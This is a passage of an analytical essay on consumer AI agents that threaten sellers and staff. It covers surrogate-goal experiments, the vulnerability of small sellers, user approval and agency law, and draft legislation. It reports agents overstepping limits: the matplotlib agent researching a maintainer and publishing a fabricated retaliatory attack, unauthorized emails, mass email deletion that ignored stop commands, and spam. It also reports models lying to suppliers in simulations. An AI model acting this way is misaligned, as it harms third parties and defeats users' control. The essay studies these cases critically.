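When an agent passes a threat to a person, that person can apply judgment the agent may lack. In DRIP-R, conversations that ended with a transfer to a human ranked at or near the top for following the policy. A second AI is a weaker safeguard, as Seymour Cash showed. But if threats are the quickest way to reach a person, consumer agents will learn to put one in every message. Firms could prevent this by letting anyone speak to a person on request, though many adopted AI agents to avoid the expense of human staff.

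The last remedy is a limit on concessions per account, enforced by the payment system rather than by the agent's instructions. If an account can receive only $50 a year in goodwill payments, an agent that believes a forged document can lose at most $50 a year on that account. The limit should not apply to refunds the firm owes, because an honest customer may have three broken parcels in a year. A dishonest customer may get around the limit by opening more accounts.

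Letting the agent judge accounts from memory is riskier. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes agents that could come to treat anyone with a return rate above 15% as a cheat, or generalize from a few small refunds to paying small claims without checking them.

### Surrogate goals

All four remedies are about when a firm should pay. *Surrogate goals* are meant to limit the damage when it doesn't. They are extra goals given to an agent so that people threaten something harmless instead of something the agent's principal cares about.

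*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead and is just as likely to get her way. If Bob's agent refuses and she follows through, she loses $100, as she would have with the ads, but Bob loses nothing.

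Bob's agent cares equally about both threats, so Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the threat of ads, but this might change how it treats people who have never heard of surrogate goals. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the simpler version, in which the agent is meant to respond to both threats in the same way.

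They tried four ways of building this into a language model:

1. **Prompting:** explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning:** train the model further on examples, so that it responds to the harmless threat as it would to the real one.
3. **Three steps:** ask the model whether a message contains a surrogate threat, have it translate any such threat into the ordinary version, and then have it answer the translation. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model that answers never sees the original threat.
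4. **Three steps with a trained translator:** do the same, but fine-tune the model that translates.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has a real threat, an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or it will spread damaging rumors. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often the model gave in. If the model gave in to the rumor threat in six of 20 runs, it should also give in to the money-burning threat in about six.

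Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. For example, an agent shouldn't start campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. In these situations, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. It had the fewest side effects overall, which makes it the best of the four methods.

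The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long out of date, and GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones, until the researchers told them not to. A firm should probably check its own agent for this weakness before trying anything more elaborate.

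Surrogate goals would protect a firm only if the person making the threat knew about them and believed that the agent really had them. A shop can't easily prove this to a stranger, although a marketplace that ran agents for both sides might be able to vouch for it. The harmless act would also have to be as expensive and legally risky for the sender as the real one. Otherwise, *k* would fall and more people would make threats. The firm would need a clear harmless equivalent for each threat, which is harder to find when the threat involves a third party, such as the student in the naming message.

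Even then, the firm would pay out as often as before. Suppose ten buyers a year threaten the grinder shop with a bad review, and its agent gives in to four of them at an extra cost of $69 each, or $276 in total. The other six post their reviews, which cost the shop $300 each, or $1,800 in total. A working surrogate goal would save the shop the $1,800, but the shop would still pay the $276.

It would also work only on people who have no use for the threatened action except as leverage. A buyer who sues wants the money, and one who writes an honest review may want other customers to read it, so neither would accept a harmless substitute. The sender of the tax message might accept one, because that buyer gains nothing by reporting the shop.

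## Small sellers, workers and individual staff as targets

Spending limits and evidence checks can protect a firm that uses software to answer customers, but the owner of the grinder shop answers them personally, after the student has gone home. A message that an airline's support team would barely notice can ruin the owner's week, and sending it can be coercion against the owner even if it wouldn't be against the airline.

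Part of the reason is Wertheimer's requirement that a coerced person have no reasonable choice but to give in. Suppose a buyer's agent threatens to post a false review claiming the grinder gave the buyer an electric shock. The threat would wrong any seller, but a national retailer can reasonably refuse to pay and let the review appear. The owner of a tiny shop may have no reasonable choice but to pay, and in that case the threat would coerce the owner but not the retailer.

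### One review message, two sellers

An honest threat also puts more pressure on a small seller. Suppose the agent sends the review message to the one-person shop and to a national retailer that sells the same grinder. The shop has 20 ratings and earns its owner $6,000 a year. The retailer sells $500,000 of these grinders a year, has 5,000 ratings for them averaging 4.8 stars, and makes $30 million in total annual profit.

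| | National retailer | One-person shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average rating | 0.0008 stars | 0.18 stars |
| Cost of the review | $19 to $34 | $300 |
| Time needed to earn that much | Up to 36 seconds | 18 days |
| Extra cost of a full refund | $69 | $69 |
| Is paying cheaper than getting the review? | No | Yes |

The retailer's loss is based on Luca's figures for independent restaurants, so a chain's real loss may be zero. The table also counts lost sales as lost income, which overstates the harm to both sellers but doesn't remove the gap between them.

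The retailer should refuse even if the review is certain to follow, because the refund costs more than the review. The small shop's owner, as before, should pay unless the threat looks like a bluff. The threat therefore works only on the shop, whether or not the buyer deserves a full refund. An agent that learned from its results would stop sending this message to retailers and keep sending it to people who work alone.

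Persistence also puts more pressure on a small seller than on a retailer with its own agent. If the owner takes four minutes to answer each email and their time is worth $15 an hour, each reply costs $1. After 70 courteous emails, the owner would have done better to pay the extra $69 at the start. A retailer's agent could answer all 70 for very little.

### What makes a target vulnerable

The share of income at risk is the easiest factor to measure, but the target's chance to contest the accusation also matters. The owner could live with a $300 loss if it came from a process that had heard both sides. Whether a target gets that chance depends on the means of pressure as well as the target. A judge hears the seller before ordering a refund, but a bad review hurts the business as soon as it appears, and the owner can only reply underneath.

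It also matters whether the target has an acceptable alternative to giving in, which courts also consider in duress cases. A trader who sells through a website, a market stall and two online marketplaces can keep trading after losing one of them, but one who depends on a single marketplace may agree to almost anything to stop a complaint from reaching it.

A seller can owe a refund without being to blame for the harm. If a courier drops a grinder, the shop may still have to refund the buyer. But a review accusing the owner of careless packing would be unfair, and so would a threat to write one.

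The last factor is whether the target has the authority to grant the demand. The owner of the grinder shop has it but the student who packs the boxes doesn't, so the student would be the wrong person to threaten even if they were richer than the owner.

### Staff and platform workers

People who answer the phone for a large company often have little power over its money. Suppose a call-center worker can approve refunds of up to $50, and an AI agent says, "Refund the $180 or we will name you in our complaint." The worker must either break a rule and perhaps lose the job, or be named in the complaint. The agent could instead have asked for a supervisor, who might be able to approve the refund.

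This worker both receives the demand and would suffer the harm, unlike the student in the naming message. The company that holds the money risks very little.

Drivers and couriers may never see a customer's demand for a refund. The customer makes it through an app, the company decides, and the driver gets the bad mark. A Shipt delivery worker in Michigan told Human Rights Watch (2025) that her pay plummeted right after two customers gave her four stars instead of her usual five. Platforms use ratings to help decide who gets the best jobs. Workers find low scores hard to challenge and can need weeks to recover from them.

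Most customers probably think of four stars as praise. If a platform averaged a worker's last 50 ratings, two fours among 48 fives would lower the average only to 4.96. One worker's account can't prove that a drop like this reduced her pay, and it is hard to check because six of the seven US companies that Human Rights Watch examined use algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay.

A platform can also *deactivate* a worker, which means blocking the account the worker uses to earn money. Futurism describes a survey of 727 rideshare drivers who had lost their accounts in the previous five years, and who named customer complaints as the leading cause. The survey, by an advocacy group called the Action Center on Race and the Economy, included only deactivated drivers, so it doesn't measure how often complaints lead to deactivation. Some of the drivers may also not have known the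 real reason. But driving is the main source of income for many of them, so even a small risk of deactivation matters.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 200 complaints blaming a driver leads to a two-week suspension, which costs the driver $1,400. Each complaint then costs drivers $7 on average. If the customer wanted an $8 refund for a missing side dish, drivers lose nearly as much as the customer gains, and the customer never finds out. An agent that files complaints automatically would have no reason to notice this loss, however large it was.

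An agent may also have a reason to blame the driver. If an app refunds customers faster when they choose "driver's fault" than when they choose "item missing", an agent that tries only to get refunds will choose "driver's fault". It would do better to report what happened ("the order came without the rice") and let the company find out whether the kitchen or the driver was responsible. If the complaint is about the driver's own conduct, such as running a red light, the customer should report the driver whether or not the company pays.

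### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh, an engineer, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that coding agents had been flooding projects like his with poor contributions. Matplotlib's maintainers had therefore begun to require that a person who understood any new code be involved in submitting it.

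The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. On February 10 it proposed a small change to three files that it claimed would make one operation 36% faster. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), it was responding to a task labeled "Good first issue", which the project reserved for human newcomers. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it, so that a beginner could learn from it. He closed the agent's request and said he did so because it came from an AI agent.

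Within about 40 minutes, the agent published a blog post of roughly 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of Shambaugh's account and reproduces parts of the attack. The agent wrote that he felt threatened by AI, was protecting his "little fiefdom" and had acted from "insecurity, plain and simple". It also presented invented details as facts. Under the closed request, it then posted a link to the blog post and told the maintainers to "judge the code, not the coder".

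In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later apologized, writing that after a decision that feels wrong, "the right move is to ask for clarification — not to escalate" (preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, 2026). The agent kept submitting code to other projects.

The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations an AI tool had invented and attributed to him, and later withdrew the article. Meanwhile, the maintainers discussed the code further and decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

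#### What the operator said

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about a week later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and offered a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

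The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work, then mostly left it alone. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, and said they had responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

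The operator also published the agent's personality file, a short document in plain English. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Its only real rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and nothing in it mentioned attacking people. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

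#### How independent was the agent?

Shambaugh later estimated, in a post copied at the AI Incident Database, a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence is the activity log. The account worked day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in.

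The log makes it very unlikely that a person did all the work by hand, but a single message from the operator could have started the attack. The operator is anonymous, has a reason to play down their own part, and may have made up the personality file. Their statement is also unclear, because one sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", while the rest suggests that a "not" is missing. More generally, 404 Media considers such agents overhyped and points out that Moltbook, a social network supposedly full of them, contained a great deal of human activity.

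*No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, concludes that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. It also notes that the attack came too quickly for human oversight to stop it. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, but they are one man's estimate. The reason for the attack may not matter much to the person under attack. Either the operator told the agent to write it, or the operator told the agent to answer people without asking first and the agent responded with an attack.

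#### Threat, retaliation or pressure?

The attack wasn't a threat in Nozick's sense, because the agent never told Shambaugh that it would publish something unless he accepted the code. He had no chance to avoid the post by complying, and the agent didn't offer to take it down in return for anything. Shambaugh still wrote that the case raised concerns about agents carrying out blackmail threats.

The agent's post was mainly retaliation, and Shambaugh called it "retaliatory" in an interview with Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. But it also put pressure on later decisions. The maintainers could still have reopened the request, and the agent posted the link where they would see it. Volunteers who read about the case also learned what might happen if they turned down an agent, and a later agent could benefit from their fear without threatening anyone.

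Shambaugh was a well-protected target. He wasn't paid for the work, so he had no wages from it to lose. He recognized the author as an AI agent, so he didn't fear a visit from an obsessive stranger. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers' sites, and he spent hours that day writing a reply that many people read. The owner of the grinder shop would have none of these advantages. Shambaugh said in the interview that he didn't consider the post libelous, and an attack on the shop could be just as hard to sue over.

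In a consumer dispute, the shop at least knows who bought the grinder, whereas Shambaugh had no idea whose agent had attacked him. His is only one case, and nobody seems to have a good count of others. In November, Matias (2026), who studies online communities, was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

### The case against sparing small sellers

A small business isn't always the weaker side, as Acme Revival's lawsuits against its own customers showed. Some small sellers deliberately send out faulty goods, expecting that buyers won't fight over $40. If agents went easy on anyone who looked small, dishonest sellers would have a good reason to look small, which they could do cheaply by opening a new storefront under a new name.

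The customer may also be poorer than the owner, who might run the shop as a hobby and have a well-paid job elsewhere. Suppose the grinder had arrived unusable and the owner still offered only $36. A customer who lives on $1,200 a month would be $144 short, or nearly four days' income.

If an agent never does more than ask politely, some valid claims will go unpaid. Suppose 1,000 customers are each owed $144 by a different small shop, and 60% of the shops pay when asked. The other 400 customers would go without the $57,600 they are owed in total. Honest shops would also lose, because they compete with shops that keep money they owe.

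This is a strong argument against letting small sellers keep what they owe, but a weaker one for threatening them with reviews, because the buyer has other ways to collect. On the earlier figures, losing in small-claims court would leave the owner $159 worse off than under the 20% offer, counting the filing fee and a lost morning. The review would cost the owner $300. An owner who wins in court loses only the morning, but the review would cost $300 even if the owner was right.

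The court message may be a gentler way to press a small shop than the review message, though it sounds harsher. It still frightens people, and a shop owner might pay rather than fight, as some of Acme's customers did. An agent that mentions court should therefore state the sum claimed, explain that the owner can dispute it, and leave enough time for a reply.

### The demand or only the means?

A seller's vulnerability seems to limit how a buyer may press a claim, but not how much the buyer may ask for. If the buyer is owed $180, a polite request for $180 seems equally acceptable whether it goes to a retailer or to a struggling shop. But 70 emails in a week, each asking for the same $180, would be a nuisance to the retailer and a serious burden on the shop's owner.

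Requests for goodwill are an exception. Few people would object if a passenger whose flight leaves late asked the airline for a voucher on top of the legal compensation. But asking the grinder shop for a free bag of coffee on top of a full refund seems greedy, because the owner doesn't owe it and would feel the cost.

A seller's vulnerability can also affect when the money is due. Suppose the shop owed a customer $5,000, nearly a year of the owner's income. The customer would still be entitled to the full amount, but insisting on payment by Friday could close the shop and leave the customer with less than monthly installments would. The owner's position is also a good reason to look for the $70 settlement in the grinder dispute.

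A driver or call-center worker doesn't owe the refund, however rich they are, so an agent shouldn't demand money from them. The points above don't explain this.

### What an agent can know about its target

A consumer agent can get some idea of a seller's size from a dispute. A product with 20 ratings probably comes from a smaller business than one with 5,000. If the same person signs every reply and most replies arrive late at night, the agent is probably writing to the owner. But a large company can sell through a site that looks handmade, and a one-person business can have a polished brand name. The messages also won't show whether the owner has savings, or whether a courier would lose their account after one more complaint.

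It would be a mistake for the agent to also search for the owner's other jobs, home address and family to judge how much pressure the owner could bear, because the same facts show where pressure would hurt most. The matplotlib agent concluded on its own that research can be used this way. An agent that uses only the order, the seller's public business details and the messages about the dispute will make some wrong guesses, but it won't have private information at hand when the seller says no.

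When the agent can't tell whether a seller is a retailer or a person working alone, it should assume the seller is working alone. If the seller turns out to be a retailer, the buyer has only given up a review threat that wouldn't have worked anyway, and may have waited a few extra days. If the agent instead mistakes a person working alone for a retailer, it could cost the owner 18 days' income over a chipped housing. In both cases, the buyer can still go to court, and can still post an honest review without offering to stay silent for money.

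An agent can usually find out whether a staff member has the authority to settle a demand by asking, "Can you approve this refund, and if not, who can?" If the answer is a supervisor or a claims address, the agent should take the demand there without naming the worker.

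## What the user must approve before an agent escalates

In early 2026, a user of OpenClaw, the free software that also ran the matplotlib agent, reported that their agent had "accidentally started a fight with Lemonade Insurance". The agent had misread the user's response and sent an email. Lemonade then began reinvestigating the case instead of instantly rejecting it, and the user thanked the AI.

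The user's short post, which OpenClaw's *Shoutouts* reproduces among other praise for the software, is the closest we have to a first-hand account. It doesn't quote the email or give Lemonade's side, so we can't tell whether the agent threatened the insurer or only argued with it. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites this as a case where it was hard to reconstruct what an agent did and why.

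If the story is true, the agent helped its user by doing something the user hadn't authorized. It still needed permission, just as a broker who bets a client's money without approval breaks the rules even if the bet pays off. The user was also lucky, because insurers can often refuse a claim over a false statement about the loss, and an agent that misreads its user could easily make such a statement.

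### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

*Agency law* determines when one person's acts count as another's. American courts often look to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which describes several ways this can happen.

An agent has *actual authority* to take a step if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take that step. This authority also covers steps the principal never mentioned but that the task requires. A buyer who asks an agent to get a refund has presumably authorized it to look up the order number.

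An agent has *apparent authority* when the other side reasonably believes it may speak for the buyer, and the buyer's own conduct created that belief. The buyer then can't easily disown what the agent agreed to. Letting the agent write from the buyer's email account probably creates that belief, so if the agent accepts the $70 settlement from the grinder shop, the deal may well bind a buyer who wanted $180.

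*Ratification* is approval after the fact. The principal can give it in words or by conduct, such as knowingly keeping the benefit, and the law then treats the act as authorized from the start. The principal has to know the important facts, so a buyer who sees only that $180 has arrived hasn't ratified a threat they never read. Ratification must also cover the whole transaction, so a buyer who reads the tax message afterward can't keep the refund and disown the threat that produced it.

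It is unclear how far these rules apply to software. The Restatement says a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways the user didn't expect. Li likewise writes that AI agents are tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners. On a strict version of this view, a buyer who uses an AI agent could be worse off than one who hires a person, because the buyer could argue that the person exceeded their instructions, while a message from the AI agent might count as the buyer's own.

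### Does "get my money back" authorize a threat?

The instruction clearly covers the request and probably a polite reminder. The dispute notice is a closer case. Going to the bank is a normal next step, but sending the notice announces a decision that the buyer hasn't made. Sending the court message announces a bigger decision, since suing would mean paying a fee and spending a morning in court. Sending the review message commits the buyer to saying something in public.

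An agent can ask for a refund without taking any of these steps, and it can find out what the buyer wants with a single question, so it's hard to say that the agent reasonably believed it had permission. That belief is even harder to defend for the tax message, because an agent shouldn't infer from a user's silence that the user wants to do something that may be a crime. An instruction to "do whatever it takes" wouldn't change that, since people who say it rarely mean it literally.

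Lawyers work under a similar limit. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to consult the client about how to pursue the client's goals, and to let the client decide whether to settle. A consumer agent should also ask the user before it settles, because accepting $70 gives up the rest of the claim.

Who is liable for a bad message depends partly on what is wrong with it. Under the Restatement, a principal can be liable for a false statement that an agent makes with apparent authority, including a defamatory one. If the agent falsely writes that the grinder gave the buyer an electric shock, the owner could therefore have a claim against the buyer, even if the buyer never saw the message. It would be harder to convict that buyer of extortion because, as with the legal tests described earlier, the crime depends on what the accused knew and intended.

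The company that provides the agent might also have to pay. Li points to a discrimination case against Workday, which sells hiring software. In 2024 a California federal court let the case proceed on the theory that a software vendor could be directly liable as the employer's agent. The ruling is preliminary and concerns employment law, so it only hints at how courts might treat consumer disputes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a forthcoming bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents.

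A sensible rule would hold users responsible for messages they read and approved, and providers responsible for threats their software sent without asking. This would give providers a reason to ask clearly, but they could also protect themselves by asking users to approve everything, which would cause other problems.

### What the user stands to lose

A full refund for the grinder is worth only $34 more to the buyer than the owner's offer. Suppose the shop sells through a marketplace that closes the accounts of buyers who threaten sellers, and the buyer's account is worth $600 to them. If a threat raises the chance of a full refund by 30 percentage points, it gains the buyer $10.20 on average. A 2% risk of losing the account costs $12 on average, which outweighs that gain, but an agent that counts only the refund will still send the threat.

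The seller may also retaliate, as Acme Revival allegedly did by suing customers who complained online. Defending against even a weak defamation lawsuit would cost the user far more than replacing a chipped grinder.

A threat to a landlord, a child's school or the only plumber in town can damage a relationship that the user needs for years, and the agent may consider only the unpaid $90. The message is also in the user's name, so the user may have to defend what it says. If an agent writes that a grinder "doesn't work" and the case goes to court, the seller can produce the email and ask why the buyer used the grinder the next day.

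### An escalation ladder

Before an agent escalates, the user must approve four things: the exact wording of the message, the factual claims in it, the person or firm it goes to, and what the user will do if the recipient refuses. The table lists these for each step, using the grinder dispute as an example.

| Step | Words | Facts to confirm | Target | What the user will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
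| 1. Request | The first instruction covers them | What is wrong and what remedy the user wants | The seller | Nothing yet |
| 2. Reminder, or a request for a supervisor | Covered, up to a set number | None, unless the agent adds some | The seller, or whoever can approve a refund | Nothing yet |
| 3. Dispute notice | User reads the message | The damage and the seller's offer | Whoever can approve a refund | Go to the bank if refused |
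| 4. Bank dispute | User reads the form | The reason, in plain words: "it arrived chipped" | The user's bank | Answer the bank's questions |
| 5. Complaint to a regulator | User reads the complaint | Each accusation, with its evidence | An office that handles such complaints | Stand by it if someone calls |
| 6. Court message | User reads the message | The sum, the reasons and any law it cites | The person or firm that owes the money | Sue if refused, knowing the fee |
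| 7. Lawsuit | User reads and signs the claim | Every statement in it | The seller, under its correct legal name | Attend the hearing |

A dispute doesn't have to go through every step. A buyer might go straight from the bank to the court, or stop after the first refusal. The order roughly follows how much each step commits the user, and the user should be able to stop at any point.

Approval should cover one step at a time. Suppose the buyer agrees on Monday to dispute the charge with the bank, and on Wednesday the owner sends a courier's photograph of an undamaged grinder. The agent should show the buyer the photograph before it files anything, because the buyer approved the dispute believing the shop had no answer to the complaint.

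The last column matters most for preventing empty threats. Before sending the dispute notice, the agent could ask, "If the shop refuses, will you ask your bank to reverse the payment?" If the buyer says no or isn't sure, the agent doesn't mention the bank in the notice.

The buyer can post an honest review whatever the shop does, so a review isn't a step on this ladder. The user should approve the review's exact words, but the agent shouldn't offer to withhold it for money. The tax and naming messages aren't on the ladder either, and a user's approval would only make the user more clearly responsible for them.

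If the user doesn't reply, the agent should wait. The user can lose a claim if a deadline passes during the wait, so the agent should ask early. US credit card holders, for example, have 60 days to report a billing error, which is plenty of time to ask for approval.

### When people click "approve" without reading

The main objection to asking for approval is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But if nearly every request is fine, people have little reason to read the next one closely.

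Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This works reasonably well for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but badly for a threat, because the shop owner may have read it by the time the user steps in.

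*Alice in Warningland*, by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013), studied more than 25 million browser warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. Part of this gap probably arose because Firefox remembered exceptions, so users didn't see the same warning again. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware warnings in either browser, which shows that people don't ignore every warning.

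Users can pay attention to approval requests more easily if the agent asks less often. Suppose an agent handles 20 disputes a year and sends six messages in each. Asking about every message would mean 120 approval requests. If 12 of the disputes settle after a polite message, eight need a notice, and four of those eight also need a filing, then asking only before each notice or filing would mean 12 approval requests, or one a month.

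The wording of the approval request also matters. "Allow the agent to continue?" encourages the user to approve without thinking. The sentence "I will file a claim in small-claims court if you do not pay by Friday", shown with the fee, gives the user something specific to disagree with. Requiring the user to answer a question about their own plans is probably better still, because they can't answer correctly by always pressing the same button. These ideas are plausible, but researchers should test them on actual disputes, because a user who is angry at a seller may read every word and still approve a terrible message.

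### When the agent ignores the instruction to ask

An approval requirement also fails if the agent doesn't ask. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait.

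The agent began deleting emails in bulk. In the messages that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue told it "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

Another OpenClaw user, the software engineer Chris Boyd, had been using an agent to email himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to his text messages, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The new permission let the agent's mistakes reach other people.

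Two cases can't show how often agents do this, and both involved early versions of software that users had set up themselves. But they suggest that the software should enforce the approval step, because a model can lose or misread an instruction given in a chat. A safer design lets the agent write drafts but requires the user's tap to send each one. An agent that lost its instructions could then draft threats but not send them. The software should also show the message exactly as it will go out, because an agent's own summary ("I followed up firmly with the shop") could hide a threat. The stop button should work outside the chat, since the model could also lose or misread an instruction to stop.

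Requiring the user's approval would have prevented the Lemonade email, or at least let the user see it first. It wouldn't help a user who turns approval off, as the matplotlib operator more or less did.

### What AI companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude follows, from everyone else Claude deals with. In a negotiation, Claude is supposed to be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. Claude is also supposed to meet the standards of a good professional, which include staying within what it has been authorized to do and not harming or deceiving third parties for a principal. On longer tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, and suggests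 that the best time to stop and ask is usually just before one.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on scope. The model should act only within the limits agreed with the user, keep side effects small, especially those that are hard to reverse, and check with the user if it isn't sure a side effect is acceptable. Under the spec, models also should not assist with illegal behavior, which should rule out plain extortion.

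Both documents suggest asking before sending a threat, since a threat affects someone else and is hard to take back. They give less guidance on which threats are acceptable. Neither has a specific rule for chargebacks or bad reviews, and the constitution discusses coercion mainly as an illegitimate way to gain power. A model could read "not harming third parties" as ruling out the court message, a reading that would cost the owner money, or as permitting the review message, since an honest review does no wrong.

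These rules are goals that models don't always meet. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending simulations, months after Anthropic published a constitution in which it told Claude not to deceive third parties. A user still needs to read the message, whatever principles the company has published.

### Consent records for purchases

Payment companies have gone further than anyone else in recording what a user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of a user's permission. Users can sign for the exact items and price if they are present or, if they will be away, sign limits in advance, such as "running shoes, under $120".

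Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, uses an example to explain what such records are for. Someone tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer's record shows an order from the customer's account, the AI company's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

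Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records, along with a signed statement of what the user allowed. The retailer would check the statement before completing the sale, and would not sell a shirt that the user had said not to buy. AP2 does part of this, but Luitel points out that it doesn't settle who bears the loss when something goes wrong, how long companies must keep the records, or how anyone can retrieve them. The US standards agency, NIST, is working on identity and permissions for agents, but its first project covers agents inside organizations and postpones work on agents from outside, such as a customer's agent writing to a shop.

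AP2's mandates cover payments, so they don't apply to threats. The tax message takes no money from the buyer and arrives in the owner's inbox, where no payment system checks it. Luitel observes the same gap when an agent submits a benefits appeal or requests a prescription refill in someone's name.

For escalation, the user could sign a similar record containing the exact message, the recipient and a statement that they intend to follow through. The seller could verify the signature, so an honest buyer's warning would be more believable than a bluff that an agent had sent without asking. This would partly prevent bluffers from making everyone's threats less credible, though a user willing to lie could still sign.

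The record would also help settle who was responsible. A user whose agent sent the tax message without their signature could show that they never approved it, while a signature would give the owner good evidence of what the user intended. Some users would probably prefer not to leave that evidence, which is an argument for requiring the record.

### The AI AGENT Act

The main proposal in Congress for regulating consumer agents is the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Reports of any later action are hard to find.

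The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would let people use an agent of their choice on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The agent could manage its user's interactions, purchases, posts and account settings there, on the same terms as the user. For example, it could write to a seller or post a review on a large marketplace. The bill would not cover the grinder shop's own website, which has far too few customers.

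Under the draft, an agent may not do anything that would foreseeably harm its user or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request. The agent's provider can't remove these duties in its terms of service, and the Federal Trade Commission could bar companies that break them.

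These duties could cover some threats. A buyer who asks for a refund doesn't reasonably expect the agent to bring up the shop's taxes, and a message that might be extortion could foreseeably harm the buyer. An agent that sent one on a large platform would probably violate the draft on both counts. But if the buyer asked for that message and it worked, the draft protects the shop's owner much less, because its duties are mostly to the user. A platform could shut out an agent that repeatedly helped with fraudulent or malicious activity, which might include repeated threats.

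The bill also leaves open the questions that matter most after an unauthorized message. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which analyzed the version Warner introduced, notes that that version doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and AI companies should share the losses when an agent acts without permission.

The draft's rules on records and complaints also favor users. The agent has to show its records to the user but not to the shop, and the user can tell it to delete them. The draft lists users, large platforms and agents as parties that could complain to the Federal Trade Commission about a violation, but not a seller who received a threat.
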